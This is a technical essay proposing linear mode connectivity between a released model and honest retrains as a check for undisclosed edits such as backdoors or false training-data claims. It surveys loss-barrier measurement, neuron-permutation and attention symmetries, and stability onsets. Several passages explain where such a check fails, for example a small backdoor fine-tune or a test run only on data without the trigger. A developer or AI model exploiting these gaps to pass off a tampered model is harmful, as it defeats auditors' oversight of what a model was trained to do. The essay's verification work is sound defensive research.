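# Linear mode connectivity as a test of whether a released model matches an honest retraining

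## Checking a released model against a retrained copy

A neural network's weights are the long list of numbers that make it up. Two networks of the same design are linearly mode connected if averaging their weights, in any proportion, gives a third network that works about as well as the originals. Networks that start from separate random weights usually lack this property, and the average of two good ones is often useless. Networks that share the early part of their training often have it, even when random details of their later training differ.

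That contrast suggests a way to check whether a developer trained a published model as described. A skeptic could retrain the model from the disclosed materials and average the two sets of weights. If the averaged model performs worse than the two originals, that would be a warning that something undisclosed happened to the published one.

### How training produces a set of weights

The loss measures how badly a network's outputs fit a set of examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gives little probability to the word that actually comes next. Training starts with initialization, which fills the weights with random numbers, and continues with stochastic gradient descent. The computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how the loss on that batch would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A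 run repeats this tens of thousands of times or more, with a new batch each time. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

Training noise is whatever varies between runs of the same recipe. Most recipes shuffle the order of their training examples, many image recipes also crop or flip pictures at random, and some recipes switch off a random fraction of the network at each step (dropout). A random number generator determines all of these choices, so other people can repeat them if the developer publishes the generator's starting value, the seed.

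Fixing the random seed does not remove numerical noise. Computers round the result of every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly, and different graphics processors (GPUs) divide up their sums differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, give an example with 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. With rounding to 16 bits, the sum is 23.390625 when the numbers are added in that order and 23.375 when the last two are swapped. Such differences accumulate over a whole run, and training still came out differently on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, the same seed and the library's deterministic settings switched on.

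### Why the files will not match

Suppose a developer publishes a model and claims that a disclosed recipe produced it. An edit is any change to the weights that the recipe does not account for. Srivastava and colleagues consider a customer who pays a company to train a model. The customer fears that the company might add data that spreads misinformation, stop the run early to save money, or insert a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes the general problem as a game between a Prover, who trained the model, and a Verifier. The Verifier must, with high probability, accept a true account of the training data and reject a false one.

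The Verifier can retrain only if the recipe is public, and usually it isn't. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 41 language model releases. All 14 that they class as open-source came with training code and enough information to replicate the data. None of the 27 that offered only open weights did. (The split is partly true by definition, since access to code and data also decided which group a release fell into, and the audit did not test whether retraining works.)

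For the minority that qualify, comparing the released file with a retrained copy by cryptographic hash is not a useful check. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and people who distribute ordinary software use it to verify copies. As *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes, any change to a model's weights changes the hash, and an honest repetition of training changes nearly all the weights.

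*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a retrained copy drifts from the original. The team retrained a billion-weight language model from DataDecide, a suite released with its data and code, using the same seed and initial weights that matched the original bit for bit. In a short probe of three such runs, 93 to 96 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed after one step, by a few parts in a million. By step 100 the gap was about 2% of the overall size of the weights, and it was nearly as large between two runs on the same machine as between runs on different machines. After the full 69,369 steps, the distance between the rerun and the original was 1.34 times the length of the original's weight vector. That is 94% of the distance between two released models with different seeds, which were 1.42 lengths apart,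 about the distance between two unrelated vectors of equal length.

Behaviour also differs between training runs, even when they share a seed. Chang and colleagues gave these models identical safety training and recorded how often each one failed to refuse on 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The rates correlated at 0.844 between runs from the same seed, barely higher than the 0.814 between runs from different seeds, and at 0.985 between two models built on the same run. A difference between the released model and the retrained one, in their files or in their answers to particular prompts, is therefore not suspicious in itself.

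Most proposals for getting round this need the developer's help. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, argue that rerunning training to check claims takes too much compute to be practical. They instead have the trainer produce a cryptographic record during the run, which slows training by a factor of up to 1.19 in their 2-billion-weight reference run. Srivastava and colleagues have the trainer log rounding decisions so that an auditor can copy them. Proof-of-learning, an older family of methods, relies on a transcript of the run with its intermediate checkpoints. *Training Leaves Traces* points out that models already in circulation lack such transcripts. A test based on linear mode connectivity would need only the data, the code, and one suitable checkpoint to start from, so it could work on a model whose developer never planned for an audit.

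### The proposed test

The core of the procedure already exists. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, copied a network at some step of its training, trained both copies to the end with different data orders and augmentations, and measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the two results. They wanted to know when a network survives having most of its weights removed, and had no interest in verification. To turn their experiment into a test of a release, replace one of the two copies with a model of uncertain history:

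1. The verifier chooses a published checkpoint as the branching point, the step up to which the two runs are supposed to be identical.
2. From there the verifier trains to the end with the disclosed data and code. The result is a rerun. One is not enough, for reasons that come up in step 5, so the verifier makes several under different training noise.
3. The verifier mixes the weights of a rerun, θ_R, with those of the released model, θ_M, as (1 − α)θ_R + αθ_M, for values of α from 0 to 1. These mixtures make up the interpolation path.
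4. For each mixture the verifier measures the loss on a fixed set of evaluation data. A rise between the endpoints is a loss barrier. The verifier also records the outputs, above all those of the two endpoints, to see how much they differ on the same inputs (their functional distance).
5. The verifier repeats steps 3 and 4 for pairs of reruns. If the released model shows a higher barrier or a larger functional distance than the reruns show among themselves, that is the warning.

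Choosing the branching point in step 1 involves a tradeoff between reliability and trust. Frankle and colleagues found that all but their smallest network failed the test when the copies branched at initialization, with error on the path climbing to the level of random guessing. All of them passed when the copies branched later, though still early in training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, report that tiny disturbances reliably make runs diverge at the start of training and that the effect fades quickly. This argues for a late branching point, which also reduces the compute each rerun needs. But the verifier has to trust everything before the branching point, and any edit made there will carry over into every rerun. Choi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a dishonest trainer declares the finished model to be the starting weights. Initial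 weights are easy to check. Chang and colleagues regenerated theirs from the seed and found that they matched the published ones exactly. A checkpoint from a few thousand steps in can't be checked this way, because repeating the steps that led to it gives different weights.

Step 5 matters just as much, and Chang and colleagues discovered why by accident. Before their main experiment, they retrained a smaller model with 150 million weights. They had committed in advance to requiring that its perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) stay within 1% of the original's logged value on each of eleven held-out text sets. It missed by as much as 4.7%. They then started a second rerun and found that two honest reruns differ from each other by at least that much, so a verifier who had stopped at the first comparison would have accused an honest developer.

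*PoTS* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method in which an auditor replays single training steps and compares the resulting weights with the trainer's. The alarm threshold is a quantile of the distances among the auditor's own randomized runs.

Setting a threshold this way takes many reruns. If the released model is honest, it is one more draw from the process that produced the reruns, so it is no likelier than any of them to lie furthest from the rest. A verifier who has n reruns and flags the release whenever it lies furthest from the rest will therefore wrongly flag an honest developer once in n + 1 times. That is one time in three with two reruns, and one in twenty with nineteen. Chang and colleagues spent about 745 GPU-hours on each full rerun of the billion-weight model, so nineteen would take about 14,000. Branching later in training reduces the compute needed.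 So does assuming a shape for the distribution of honest distances instead of counting ranks, if the verifier is willing to defend the assumption. The calculation also assumes that the developer's hardware does not by itself set the release apart. It is mildly reassuring that, on the jailbreak measure, Chang and colleagues could not detect that two reruns on their own machines were more alike than a rerun and the original.

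No known study has run this whole procedure on a released model with an edit planted in it. The case for the test is an inference from experiments run for other reasons, mostly to understand training or to merge models. The closest studies address different questions. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives tests for whether two models were trained independently, using only their weights, but these do not distinguish two models with a common ancestor from a model and its own fine-tune (a version trained further on new data). A rerun and a release share an ancestor by design, so a verifier would learn nothing about an edit from the result "not independent". *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) applies mode connectivity to tampered models, but it uses curved paths between models to repair them.

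### Three premises and two errors

The inference from "there is a barrier, or an unusual distance" to "somebody edited this model" rests on three claims:

1. Honest runs share a basin. Models that start from the published checkpoint and follow the recipe end in one region of low loss, within which the straight line between any two of them stays low, whatever their training noise.
2. An edited model leaves that basin or, if it stays inside, lies functionally further from the honest reruns than they lie from one another.
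3. The evaluation data reveal the difference. The barrier or the distance shows up on the inputs that the verifier actually chose.

Premise 1 has the most direct support, since Frankle and colleagues tested something very close to it, though on image classifiers. But the reason to believe it is also a reason to doubt premise 2. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) reports that linear connectivity typically appears when two models share an early stretch of training, or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other. If a developer trains a model honestly to the end and then fine-tunes a backdoor into it, the model still shares that early stretch with every rerun, so their common history doesn't distinguish it from an honest model. Seddik and colleagues add that backdoors tend to change the weights so little that checks based on retraining a segment of the run and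 comparing weights fail to catch them. Premise 2 therefore needs its second half, about functional distance. Testing only for barriers would assume that edits move a model out of the basin, and there is no obvious reason why a small edit should.

Premise 3 raises a separate concern, because a model can be in the wrong region of weight space and still have low loss on data that doesn't expose the problem. A backdoored model behaves like a regular one when the trigger is absent, and a verifier normally does not know the trigger. *Bridging Mode Connectivity* found a curved path between an ordinary image classifier and one trained to withstand deliberately corrupted inputs, with no barrier in the ordinary loss. The loss on corrupted inputs did have a barrier along the same path.

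The test raises a false alarm, flagging an honest release, if premise 1 fails or if the verifier has too few reruns to know how much honest models vary. It misses an edit, passing a tampered model, if premise 2 or premise 3 fails. Stricter thresholds reduce missed edits but increase false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a judge can penalize the auditor for raising a false alarm. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than the original training is nearly certain to miss a false account of the data that differs from the truth in only a few examples. Full reruns avoid that limit because they use all the disclosed data, but they still don't make a small edit distinguishable from training noise.

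## Loss barriers, linear connectivity and basins

The proposed test checks whether loss rises along the straight line between the weights of a rerun and those of the released model. To measure the rise, the verifier needs a baseline. Researchers use two baselines, which can give different results for the same pair of models.

### Two baselines

Write L(α) for the loss of the mixture (1 − α)θ_R + αθ_M, so that L(0) is the rerun's loss and L(1) is the released model's. Frankle and colleagues take the highest value anywhere on the interpolation path and subtract the mean of the two endpoints:

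B_mean = max L(α) − ½ [L(0) + L(1)]

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, draw a straight line between the two endpoint losses and take the largest excess above it:

B_line = max { L(α) − [(1 − α) L(0) + α L(1)] }

If the endpoints have equal loss, the line is flat and the formulas agree. If they don't, Entezari and colleagues prefer their own version, because it assigns no barrier to a loss that changes at a steady rate from one model to the other. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, use the line as well. Here are both formulas applied to three invented paths, with error rates in percent and barriers in percentage points:

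| Error at α = 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | B_mean | B_line |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12, 10, 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 6.5, 8, 9.5, 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 10, 11, 11, 11 | 3 | 3.5 |

On the second path, B_mean is 3 points only because one model is worse than the other. The worse endpoint is itself on the path, so B_mean can never be smaller than half the gap between the endpoints. On the third path, the error climbs quickly and then levels off, and B_line is larger than B_mean, so neither formula is always stricter. Both formulas can give a positive barrier even when no mixture is worse than both originals, as on the third path.

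The line is the better baseline for checking a release. A difference in quality between the released model and the reruns is a separate finding, which the verifier can read directly from the endpoints. B_mean mixes that difference with changes in loss between the endpoints. A verifier who uses B_line has to report the endpoint losses too, because a model that is worse than it should be (the developer stopped training early, say) could show no barrier.

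Both formulas also miss dips, where a mixture has lower loss than either original, because a barrier is never negative. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calls this an important shortcoming of the measure.

### Choices that change the number

Frankle and colleagues measure error, the share of examples that a classifier gets wrong. A network that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time, so the error barrier between two models with 8% error can't be much above 82 percentage points. Loss has no upper limit, and it also depends on how confident the network is in its answers.

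A result from Ainsworth and colleagues shows how much the choice can matter. They trained five small networks on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, reordered the neurons to match, and averaged all five networks. The average was worse than all five originals in training loss and test accuracy, but better than all of them in test loss. Its training loss was 0.0141, compared with 0.0000 for each original. Its test accuracy was 98.31%, compared with 98.54% to 98.71% for the originals, and its test loss was 0.073, compared with 0.11 to 0.15.

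Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found a larger gap between accuracy and loss. They averaged independently trained networks that were many times wider than usual (with more neurons per layer). The averaged networks kept almost all of the accuracy, but their loss stayed high. The team attributes this to the averaged network's signal at layer ℓ being close to (1/2)^ℓ times the sum of the two originals' signals. After many layers the outputs are ranked correctly but are far too small, so the network gives the right answer with almost no confidence. When the team multiplied the outputs by a single constant, fitted on a fifth of the test data, the loss barrier fell close to zero. A verifier who uses loss should decide in advance whether to allow this correction.

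The choice between training and test data mattered less in the experiments of Frankle and colleagues. The two gave essentially identical barriers for their three smaller networks. For the two larger ones, which classify ImageNet photographs, barriers were slightly higher on training data throughout. One of these, Inception-v3, passed the test on held-out images from a certain branching point onward but failed it on training images at every branching point they tried. A verifier has the disclosed training data and can measure barriers on both.

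Measuring each mixture takes only one pass over the evaluation data, so it is easy to measure more of them. A coarse grid can miss the peak, so it can understate a barrier but not exaggerate it. Entezari and colleagues measured only the midpoint, after finding that its value differed from the true maximum by less than 0.0001. This suits two networks trained with the same recipe, where there is no reason for the peak to fall nearer one than the other. A rerun and an edited release lack this symmetry. Eleven mixing weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, would be a reasonable minimum, and they include the midpoint. The 30 values that Frankle and colleagues used do not include it, if the endpoints are among them.

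The tolerance matters more. Frankle and colleagues treat an error increase under 2% as no barrier. They chose this margin to allow for noise and to match the small increases that earlier researchers had accepted along curved paths. According to Sharma and colleagues, the usual threshold is the measurement's sampling noise, which can be much smaller. For a model with 8% error on 10,000 test images, the standard error is about 0.27 points, so the 2% tolerance is about seven times the noise. An edit that raised the error at the midpoint by one point would pass under that tolerance. Neither threshold measures how much honest runs vary, so the proposed test compares the release's barriers with those among the reruns.

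Many image classifiers contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each neuron's signal using a mean and variance recorded during training and stored with the weights. Mixing two sets of weights tends to shrink the signals, so the recorded values no longer fit and the merged network fails. A verifier who doesn't recompute these statistics for the merged network could wrongly accuse an honest developer. Ainsworth and colleagues recommend recomputing them, and did so for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Their smaller networks did not have this problem because they used layer normalization, which computes its statistics afresh from each input. Most language models use layer normalization or a close relative, so the problem mainly affects image classifiers.

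### Curved paths

Two models are mode connected if a path through weight space joins them and the loss stays low along the whole path. The path can have any shape, whereas linear mode connectivity requires a straight line.

This condition is very easy to meet. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Garipov and colleagues showed in 2018 that simple curves, such as a chain of straight segments, can join image classifiers from separate training runs. In the same year, Draxler and colleagues started from the straight line between two networks, inserted points along it, and optimized those points until the path avoided regions of high loss. Frankle and colleagues expect that such curves connect all the networks they examined, including pairs whose averaged weights do no better than random guessing.

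The early methods could not connect every pair of models, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* describes later methods that connect pairs the early ones could not. Its own method connects two image generators that started from different random weights, and does the same for two models that match images with captions. The method moves some layers of one model a short way toward the other, rescales them, trains the result until its loss is low again, and repeats. Because it retrains the model at every step, its success reflects the quality of the search at least as much as any relationship between the two models.

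Testing for a curved path would therefore be almost useless for checking a release. Nearly any competent model of the same design would pass, and if the search for a path failed, the developer could blame the search. Testing the straight line requires no search because the two models completely determine it, and unrelated models usually fail this test.

### What a basin is

Researchers often say that two models with no barrier between them lie in the same basin, and Entezari and colleagues use the word this way. Ainsworth and colleagues mean something stronger, a region where the loss is approximately convex. A convex function, like a bowl, never curves downward along any straight line. A single barrier-free line between two models can't show that the loss is approximately convex across the whole region.

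A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a model has only two weights, u and v, and the low-loss region is a flat valley in the shape of an L. One arm covers u from 0 to 3 and v from 0 to 1. The other covers u from 0 to 1 and v from 0 to 3. Inside the valley the loss is zero, and outside it the loss is the squared distance to the nearest point of the valley. Now place three models:

- A at (3, 0.5), near the end of the horizontal arm
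- B at (0.5, 0.5), in the corner
- C at (0.5, 3), at the end of the vertical arm

The line from A to B stays inside the horizontal arm, and the line from B to C stays inside the vertical one, so neither has a barrier. The line from A to C cuts across the outside of the corner. Its midpoint, (1.75, 1.75), is 0.75 from the valley and has a loss of about 0.56. So A is linearly connected to B, and B to C, but A is not linearly connected to C.

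Linear connectivity is therefore not transitive, so it doesn't divide models neatly into basins. If a released model sits at B and two honest reruns sit at A and C, the release connects to both reruns, though the reruns don't connect to each other. If the release sits at A and the reruns at B and C, it connects only to the rerun at B. "Shares a basin with the reruns" is shorthand for a set of pairwise results, and the verifier has to measure every pair, which means 15 lines for one release and five reruns.

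Three models can have no loss barrier between any two of them and still have a high-loss average. For example, they could sit at the corners of a triangular valley that surrounds a hill. The straight paths between them would stay in the valley, but the average of all three would lie on the hill. Sharma and colleagues tested averages of three networks, after reordering their neurons, and found that the barriers shrank as the networks got wider. Such a hill doesn't affect the release test, which mixes only two models at a time, but it would matter to a verifier who tried to save time by averaging all the reruns first and comparing the release with the average.

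### One function, two sets of weights

A barrier means that the straight line between two models leaves the low-loss region, but the models may still have learned the same things.

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function, and passes the result on. A common choice of function is relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, a network with one input x and two hidden neurons can compute relu(x) + relu(−x). The first term is x when x is positive, the second is −x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise, so the network outputs |x|. The neurons' input weights are (1, −1) and their output weights are (1, 1).

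Swapping the two neurons changes the input weights to (−1, 1) and leaves the output weights at (1, 1). The network still computes |x|, since addition doesn't depend on order. But averaging the weights of the two copies gives input weights of (0, 0), so the midpoint network outputs 0 for every x. If the correct answer is |x| and x has mean 0 and variance 1, both copies have a squared error of 0, while the midpoint's average squared error is the mean of x², which is 1. The barrier between these two functionally identical networks is therefore 1 under either formula.

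The mixture at α outputs |1 − 2α| times the correct answer, so its loss is (1 − |1 − 2α|)². The loss is 0.25 at α = 0.25 and reaches 1 at the midpoint. A grid of 30 evenly spaced values of α, endpoints included, skips the midpoint, so the highest loss measured is 0.93. For comparison, if x follows a normal distribution, a network that always answered with the average value of |x| would have a loss of 0.36.

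Real networks have far more neurons to rearrange. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, and the choices multiply across layers. Ainsworth and colleagues calculate that a modest network with three layers of 512 neurons has at least 10^3498 equivalent arrangements of its weights.

Like reordering neurons, multiplying a relu neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If both weights were originally 1, averaging the original and rescaled neurons gives an input weight of 5.5 and an output weight of 0.55, so the output is about three times too large. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because ordinary training tends to settle on a balanced scale. That is a fair assumption about training, but it doesn't cover changes someone might make to the file afterwards.

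If a developer reordered some neurons while converting the model for other hardware, its behaviour would not change, but the test would still flag it. A barrier is evidence about the model's weights, and a verifier needs more information before treating it as evidence about the model's behaviour.

### Permutation alignment

If reordering a network's neurons can create a loss barrier, undoing the reordering should remove it. Permutation alignment reorders one network's neurons to match another's before mixing the two networks. In the |x| example, this takes a single swap.

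Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, the neurons in most solutions found by ordinary training could be reordered so that no barriers remained between the solutions. They could not test this directly, because a layer of only 16 neurons, the limit of their exhaustive search, already has about 2 × 10^13 orderings. Instead, they compared the barriers between separately trained networks with those between random reorderings of one trained network. Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the two sets of barriers looked similar.

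That fits the conjecture but doesn't establish it. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that the same pattern would appear if separate runs found solutions that no reordering could connect. Better evidence required finding the reorderings.

*Git Re-Basin* gives three ways to do so. Activation matching runs the same data through both networks and pairs up neurons that respond alike. Weight matching needs no data and looks for the ordering of one network's neurons that brings its weights as close as possible to the other's. The best ordering of one layer depends on the orderings of its neighbours, and solving for all layers at once is intractable, so the algorithm solves one layer exactly while holding the others fixed, then moves to another, and repeats until nothing changes. This took 33 seconds for a ResNet-50. The third method trains an ordering to lower the loss at the midpoint between the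 two networks. It gives the best results but takes much more computation.

Weight matching removed the barrier between two independently trained ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only when the networks were much wider than standard, up to 32 times. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50 at its normal width, the barrier fell by 67%. The merged model reached 51% accuracy, compared with about 76% for an unmerged ResNet-50.

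The paper lists cases where its alignment methods fail, including narrow networks, networks early in training, and a newer image architecture called ConvNeXt. Alignment also doesn't remove the barriers between runs that start from the same initialization and then diverge. But Sharma and colleagues stress that failing to find a suitable reordering doesn't show that none exists.

Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that compute the same function but have a loss barrier between them that no reordering of neurons can remove. Each network has two hidden layers of two neurons and decides whether a point (x₁, x₂) in a square satisfies both x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One processes x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both output exactly −relu(x₁) − relu(−x₂) everywhere on the square. With the neurons in their original order, the network midway between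 them in weight space outputs −1 for every input, so it rejects every point, including the quarter of the square it should accept. None of the four possible orderings removes the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues built these weights by hand, and they suspect that ordinary training is biased away from such pairs.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the existing evidence supported only the claim that a reordering can be found for each pair of networks. This does not show that the whole collection fits into one basin, which would require a single reordering of each network that works for all pairs at once. Their own results on three networks are an early sign that such reorderings may exist for very wide networks.

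### Width and neuron identity

Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks with no shared training history can be connected with little loss of accuracy, even without reordering their units. Researchers had generally assumed that wide networks are easier to connect because they offer more reorderings to choose from. For VGG-11 classifiers at 16 times normal width, the averaged model lost 1.3 points of accuracy without reordering and 7.0 with it. For ResNet-20 at 32 times normal width, it lost 2.7 points without reordering and 5.1 with it.

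If this held for released models, it would undermine the test, because a missing barrier would no longer suggest a shared history. It may not, since the experiments used small image datasets and extreme widths, and the effect depended on weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small. At ordinary widths, independently trained models usually show a large barrier. Entezari and colleagues report a barrier of 0.90 between independent ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, meaning that a model between the two does no better than random guessing. They also found that extra depth raises barriers, while extra width raises them at first and then lowers them. Before relying on the test for a particular architecture, a verifier could check that independently trained models of that design do show a barrier.

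*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) examines what determines which feature each neuron learns. In a standard layer, all neurons are interchangeable at the outset, so the random initialization determines the assignment. This helps explain why a shared start matters so much for the release test, because a rerun from the published checkpoint begins with features already assigned to neurons. Frankle and colleagues' results show that sharing only the initialization is usually not enough for linear connectivity.

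A designer can also make neurons distinguishable on purpose, for instance by freezing a different random subset of each neuron's weights. Independent runs may then learn the same feature in the same neuron, so their weights can be averaged without alignment. Bürgin and colleagues show why this sometimes fails. A neuron with no connection to a certain pixel can still compute a feature that uses that pixel if neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, so on real data it remains interchangeable with the others. In their analysis, whether a feature stays in the same neuron depends on how much larger the weights would have to be for a different neuron to compute it. Training favours small weights, so a large difference in weight size keeps each feature where it is.

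### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have symmetries that reordering doesn't cover. An attention head uses two weight matrices, the query and key matrices, to compute a score for how strongly one word should draw on another. The score depends only on the product of the two matrices, so flipping the sign of every entry in both leaves it unchanged. But averaging the original with the flipped copy makes both matrices zero, and the head then treats all words alike. This is the same problem as in the |x| example, except that reordering neurons can't fix it.

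Sign flips belong to a much larger family of weight changes that leave a model's output the same. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole family for the basic form of attention. Within each head, any invertible matrix can multiply the query weights as long as its inverse multiplies the key weights. The same holds separately for the value and output weights, and the heads can change places. For a head of size 128, the query and key matrices alone allow 128 × 128 = 16,384 continuous degrees of freedom.

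Many recent language models use rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between two words as a rotation between the query and key matrices. With this encoding, a transformation of those matrices cancels only if it is compatible with every such rotation. Tran and colleagues prove that this leaves a much smaller family of transformations, with 128 degrees of freedom in the same example. The family still includes the sign flip, and the restriction does not apply to the value and output matrices. Tran and colleagues also built an alignment method for these symmetries and report that whether transformers connect linearly depends crucially on the position encoding. A verifier would need a method of this kind to rule out a harmless rearrangement of a language model, because matching neurons alone could leave the barrier in place.

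### Should a verifier align the models first?

Aligning the neurons should not normally be necessary, because the reruns and the release are supposed to share a branching point, so their neurons should already correspond. Alignment is more useful when a barrier appears. If someone merely reordered the neurons of an honest model, weight matching has a good chance of finding the order, since Ainsworth and colleagues recovered a known random permutation exactly in a handful of trials. The barrier and the distance between the weights should then both fall to the levels seen among the reruns. Nobody appears to have tried this check on a released model.

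Aligning every model from the start would weaken the test. Alignment is meant to connect networks with different histories, and it can succeed even when their training data differ. Ainsworth and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into two skewed parts. One had 20% of the examples from the first fifty classes and 80% of those from the rest, and the other had the reverse. After weight matching, a mixture of two networks trained on these parts had lower test loss than either original. A developer who had lied about the training data in a similar way might therefore pass an aligned test, so the absence of a barrier is weaker evidence of honesty after alignment than without it.

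## When runs with different data order share a basin

The release test compares models that start from a common checkpoint and assumes that honest runs from that point end up linearly connected. Frankle and colleagues studied when this holds by running their copy-and-interpolate experiment from many branching points k, a procedure they call instability analysis.

Copies that branch at step k = 0 share only their initial weights, while copies that branch at the last step are identical, so the barrier between them is zero by definition. The barrier has to disappear somewhere in between. The stability onset is the earliest branching point from which the copies end up linearly connected.

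### Five image classifiers

Frankle and colleagues ran this on five networks, with three initializations for each and three data orders per initialization, which gave nine comparisons at every branching point. Only LeNet, a network of 266,000 weights that reads handwritten digits, was stable from initialization. Its error rose by less than a percentage point along the path. The other four became stable later, as measured by test error (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

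| Network | Images | Stability onset | Share of training | Test error at onset | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

The last two columns show that the network still had a lot to learn when the copies parted, so nearly finished training can't explain why they stay together. At its onset, ResNet-50 still got more than half of the test images wrong, yet both copies went on to learn from images in different orders without a barrier forming between them.

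These onsets are approximate. When measured on training images, the onset came later for ResNet-50 and never occurred for Inception-v3. The 2% tolerance also applies to the mean of nine comparisons, so individual pairs can exceed it. Because a verifier has only one release to judge, branching somewhat after the measured onset would be prudent.

Frankle and colleagues tested whether later branching shrinks the barrier only because the copies have fewer steps left in which to separate. They repeated the experiment on ResNet-20 and VGG-16, but gave the copies a full-length training run wherever they branched and reset the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to the start of its schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from the original ones. At least for these two networks, then, the barrier depends on the state of the network at the branching point, not on the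 number of steps left.

*Linear Mode Connectivity in Branching SGD Trajectories*, an unpublished work in progress by Shapira, independently varies the number of training steps two copies of a network share and the number they then take separately. When the copies had shared only a little training, the barrier between them grew the longer they trained apart. With enough shared training, the barrier stayed low however long they trained apart, although their weights and predictions kept diverging. On CIFAR-10, two copies of a network with about 50% accuracy were still connected after both had reached about 70%. The barrier clearly stayed low on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but less clearly on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset. Shapira used only two initializations per network, so this is supporting evidence at most.

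Frankle and colleagues also compared the two copies at every epoch. When ResNet-20 and VGG-16 branched at initialization, the barrier grew about as fast as it could, given that the mixtures can do no worse than random guessing. When they branched after the onset, the copies were generally connected at every epoch. If a developer publishes intermediate checkpoints, a verifier could compare each one with a rerun at the same step, though nobody seems to have tried this. A barrier that first appeared at one checkpoint would suggest that the developer's run departed from the recipe between that checkpoint and the previous one.

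### Connected models can be far apart

Connected copies can still differ substantially in their weights. For copies that branched at the onset of stability, Frankle and colleagues compared the straight-line distance between the finished copies with the straight-line distance from a network's initial weights to its final ones. The first distance was more than half of the second for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3, and about a quarter for ResNet-50. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were still closer to their initial weights than to their final ones when they became stable, so most of their movement came after the copies branched.

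The distance falls linearly with the logarithm of k as the branching point moves later. It doesn't change in any special way at the onset, so one could not tell from distances alone where the barrier vanished.

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found an even looser relationship. Some pairs of simple networks had weight vectors almost at right angles, as unrelated vectors would be, yet had almost no barrier between them. Some deeper networks had a barrier even though the angles between them were similar to those between connected shallower networks. The large distance between the language model that Chang and colleagues retrained and the original therefore doesn't show whether a barrier separates them.

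### How a barrier forms

*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) compares training to descending a mountainside with ridges at various heights. Two copies of a model that separate on top of a high ridge can go down opposite sides and end up with the ridge between them. If they separate lower down, on one side of that ridge, the slope carries both the same way, and they end up with at most a smaller ridge between them.

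They tested this on ResNet-20 by branching at epochs 0, 1, 2 and 15 and measuring the training error between the copies throughout training. Copies that branched at initialization always had a wide region of high error between them. Copies that branched after an epoch or two descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 further epochs a lower error barrier formed between them and lasted until the end of training. Copies that branched at epoch 15 had only a bump in error between them. Earlier branching also produced a wider angle between the final models.

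The mountainside is a metaphor, fitted to one network on one dataset, and it doesn't predict where the ridges are. Singh and colleagues add a formula that goes further. Let d be the difference between the two finished models' weights, and let H₁ and H₂ be their Hessians, the matrices that record how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training has brought both models to a minimum, the barrier above the straight line between their losses is approximately

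B(α) ≈ ½ α(1 − α) dᵀ[αH₁ + (1 − α)H₂]d

When the curvature is the same at both ends, the highest point is the midpoint, where the formula reduces to dᵀHd/8.

Copies can therefore drift far apart, mostly along flat directions, before the loss between them rises noticeably. Suppose that two models differ by 10 units in a direction with curvature 0.001 and by 0.1 units in a direction with curvature 10. Each difference contributes 0.1 to dᵀHd, so the predicted barrier is 0.2/8 = 0.025. Half of that barrier comes from the second difference, though it is one hundredth the size of the first.

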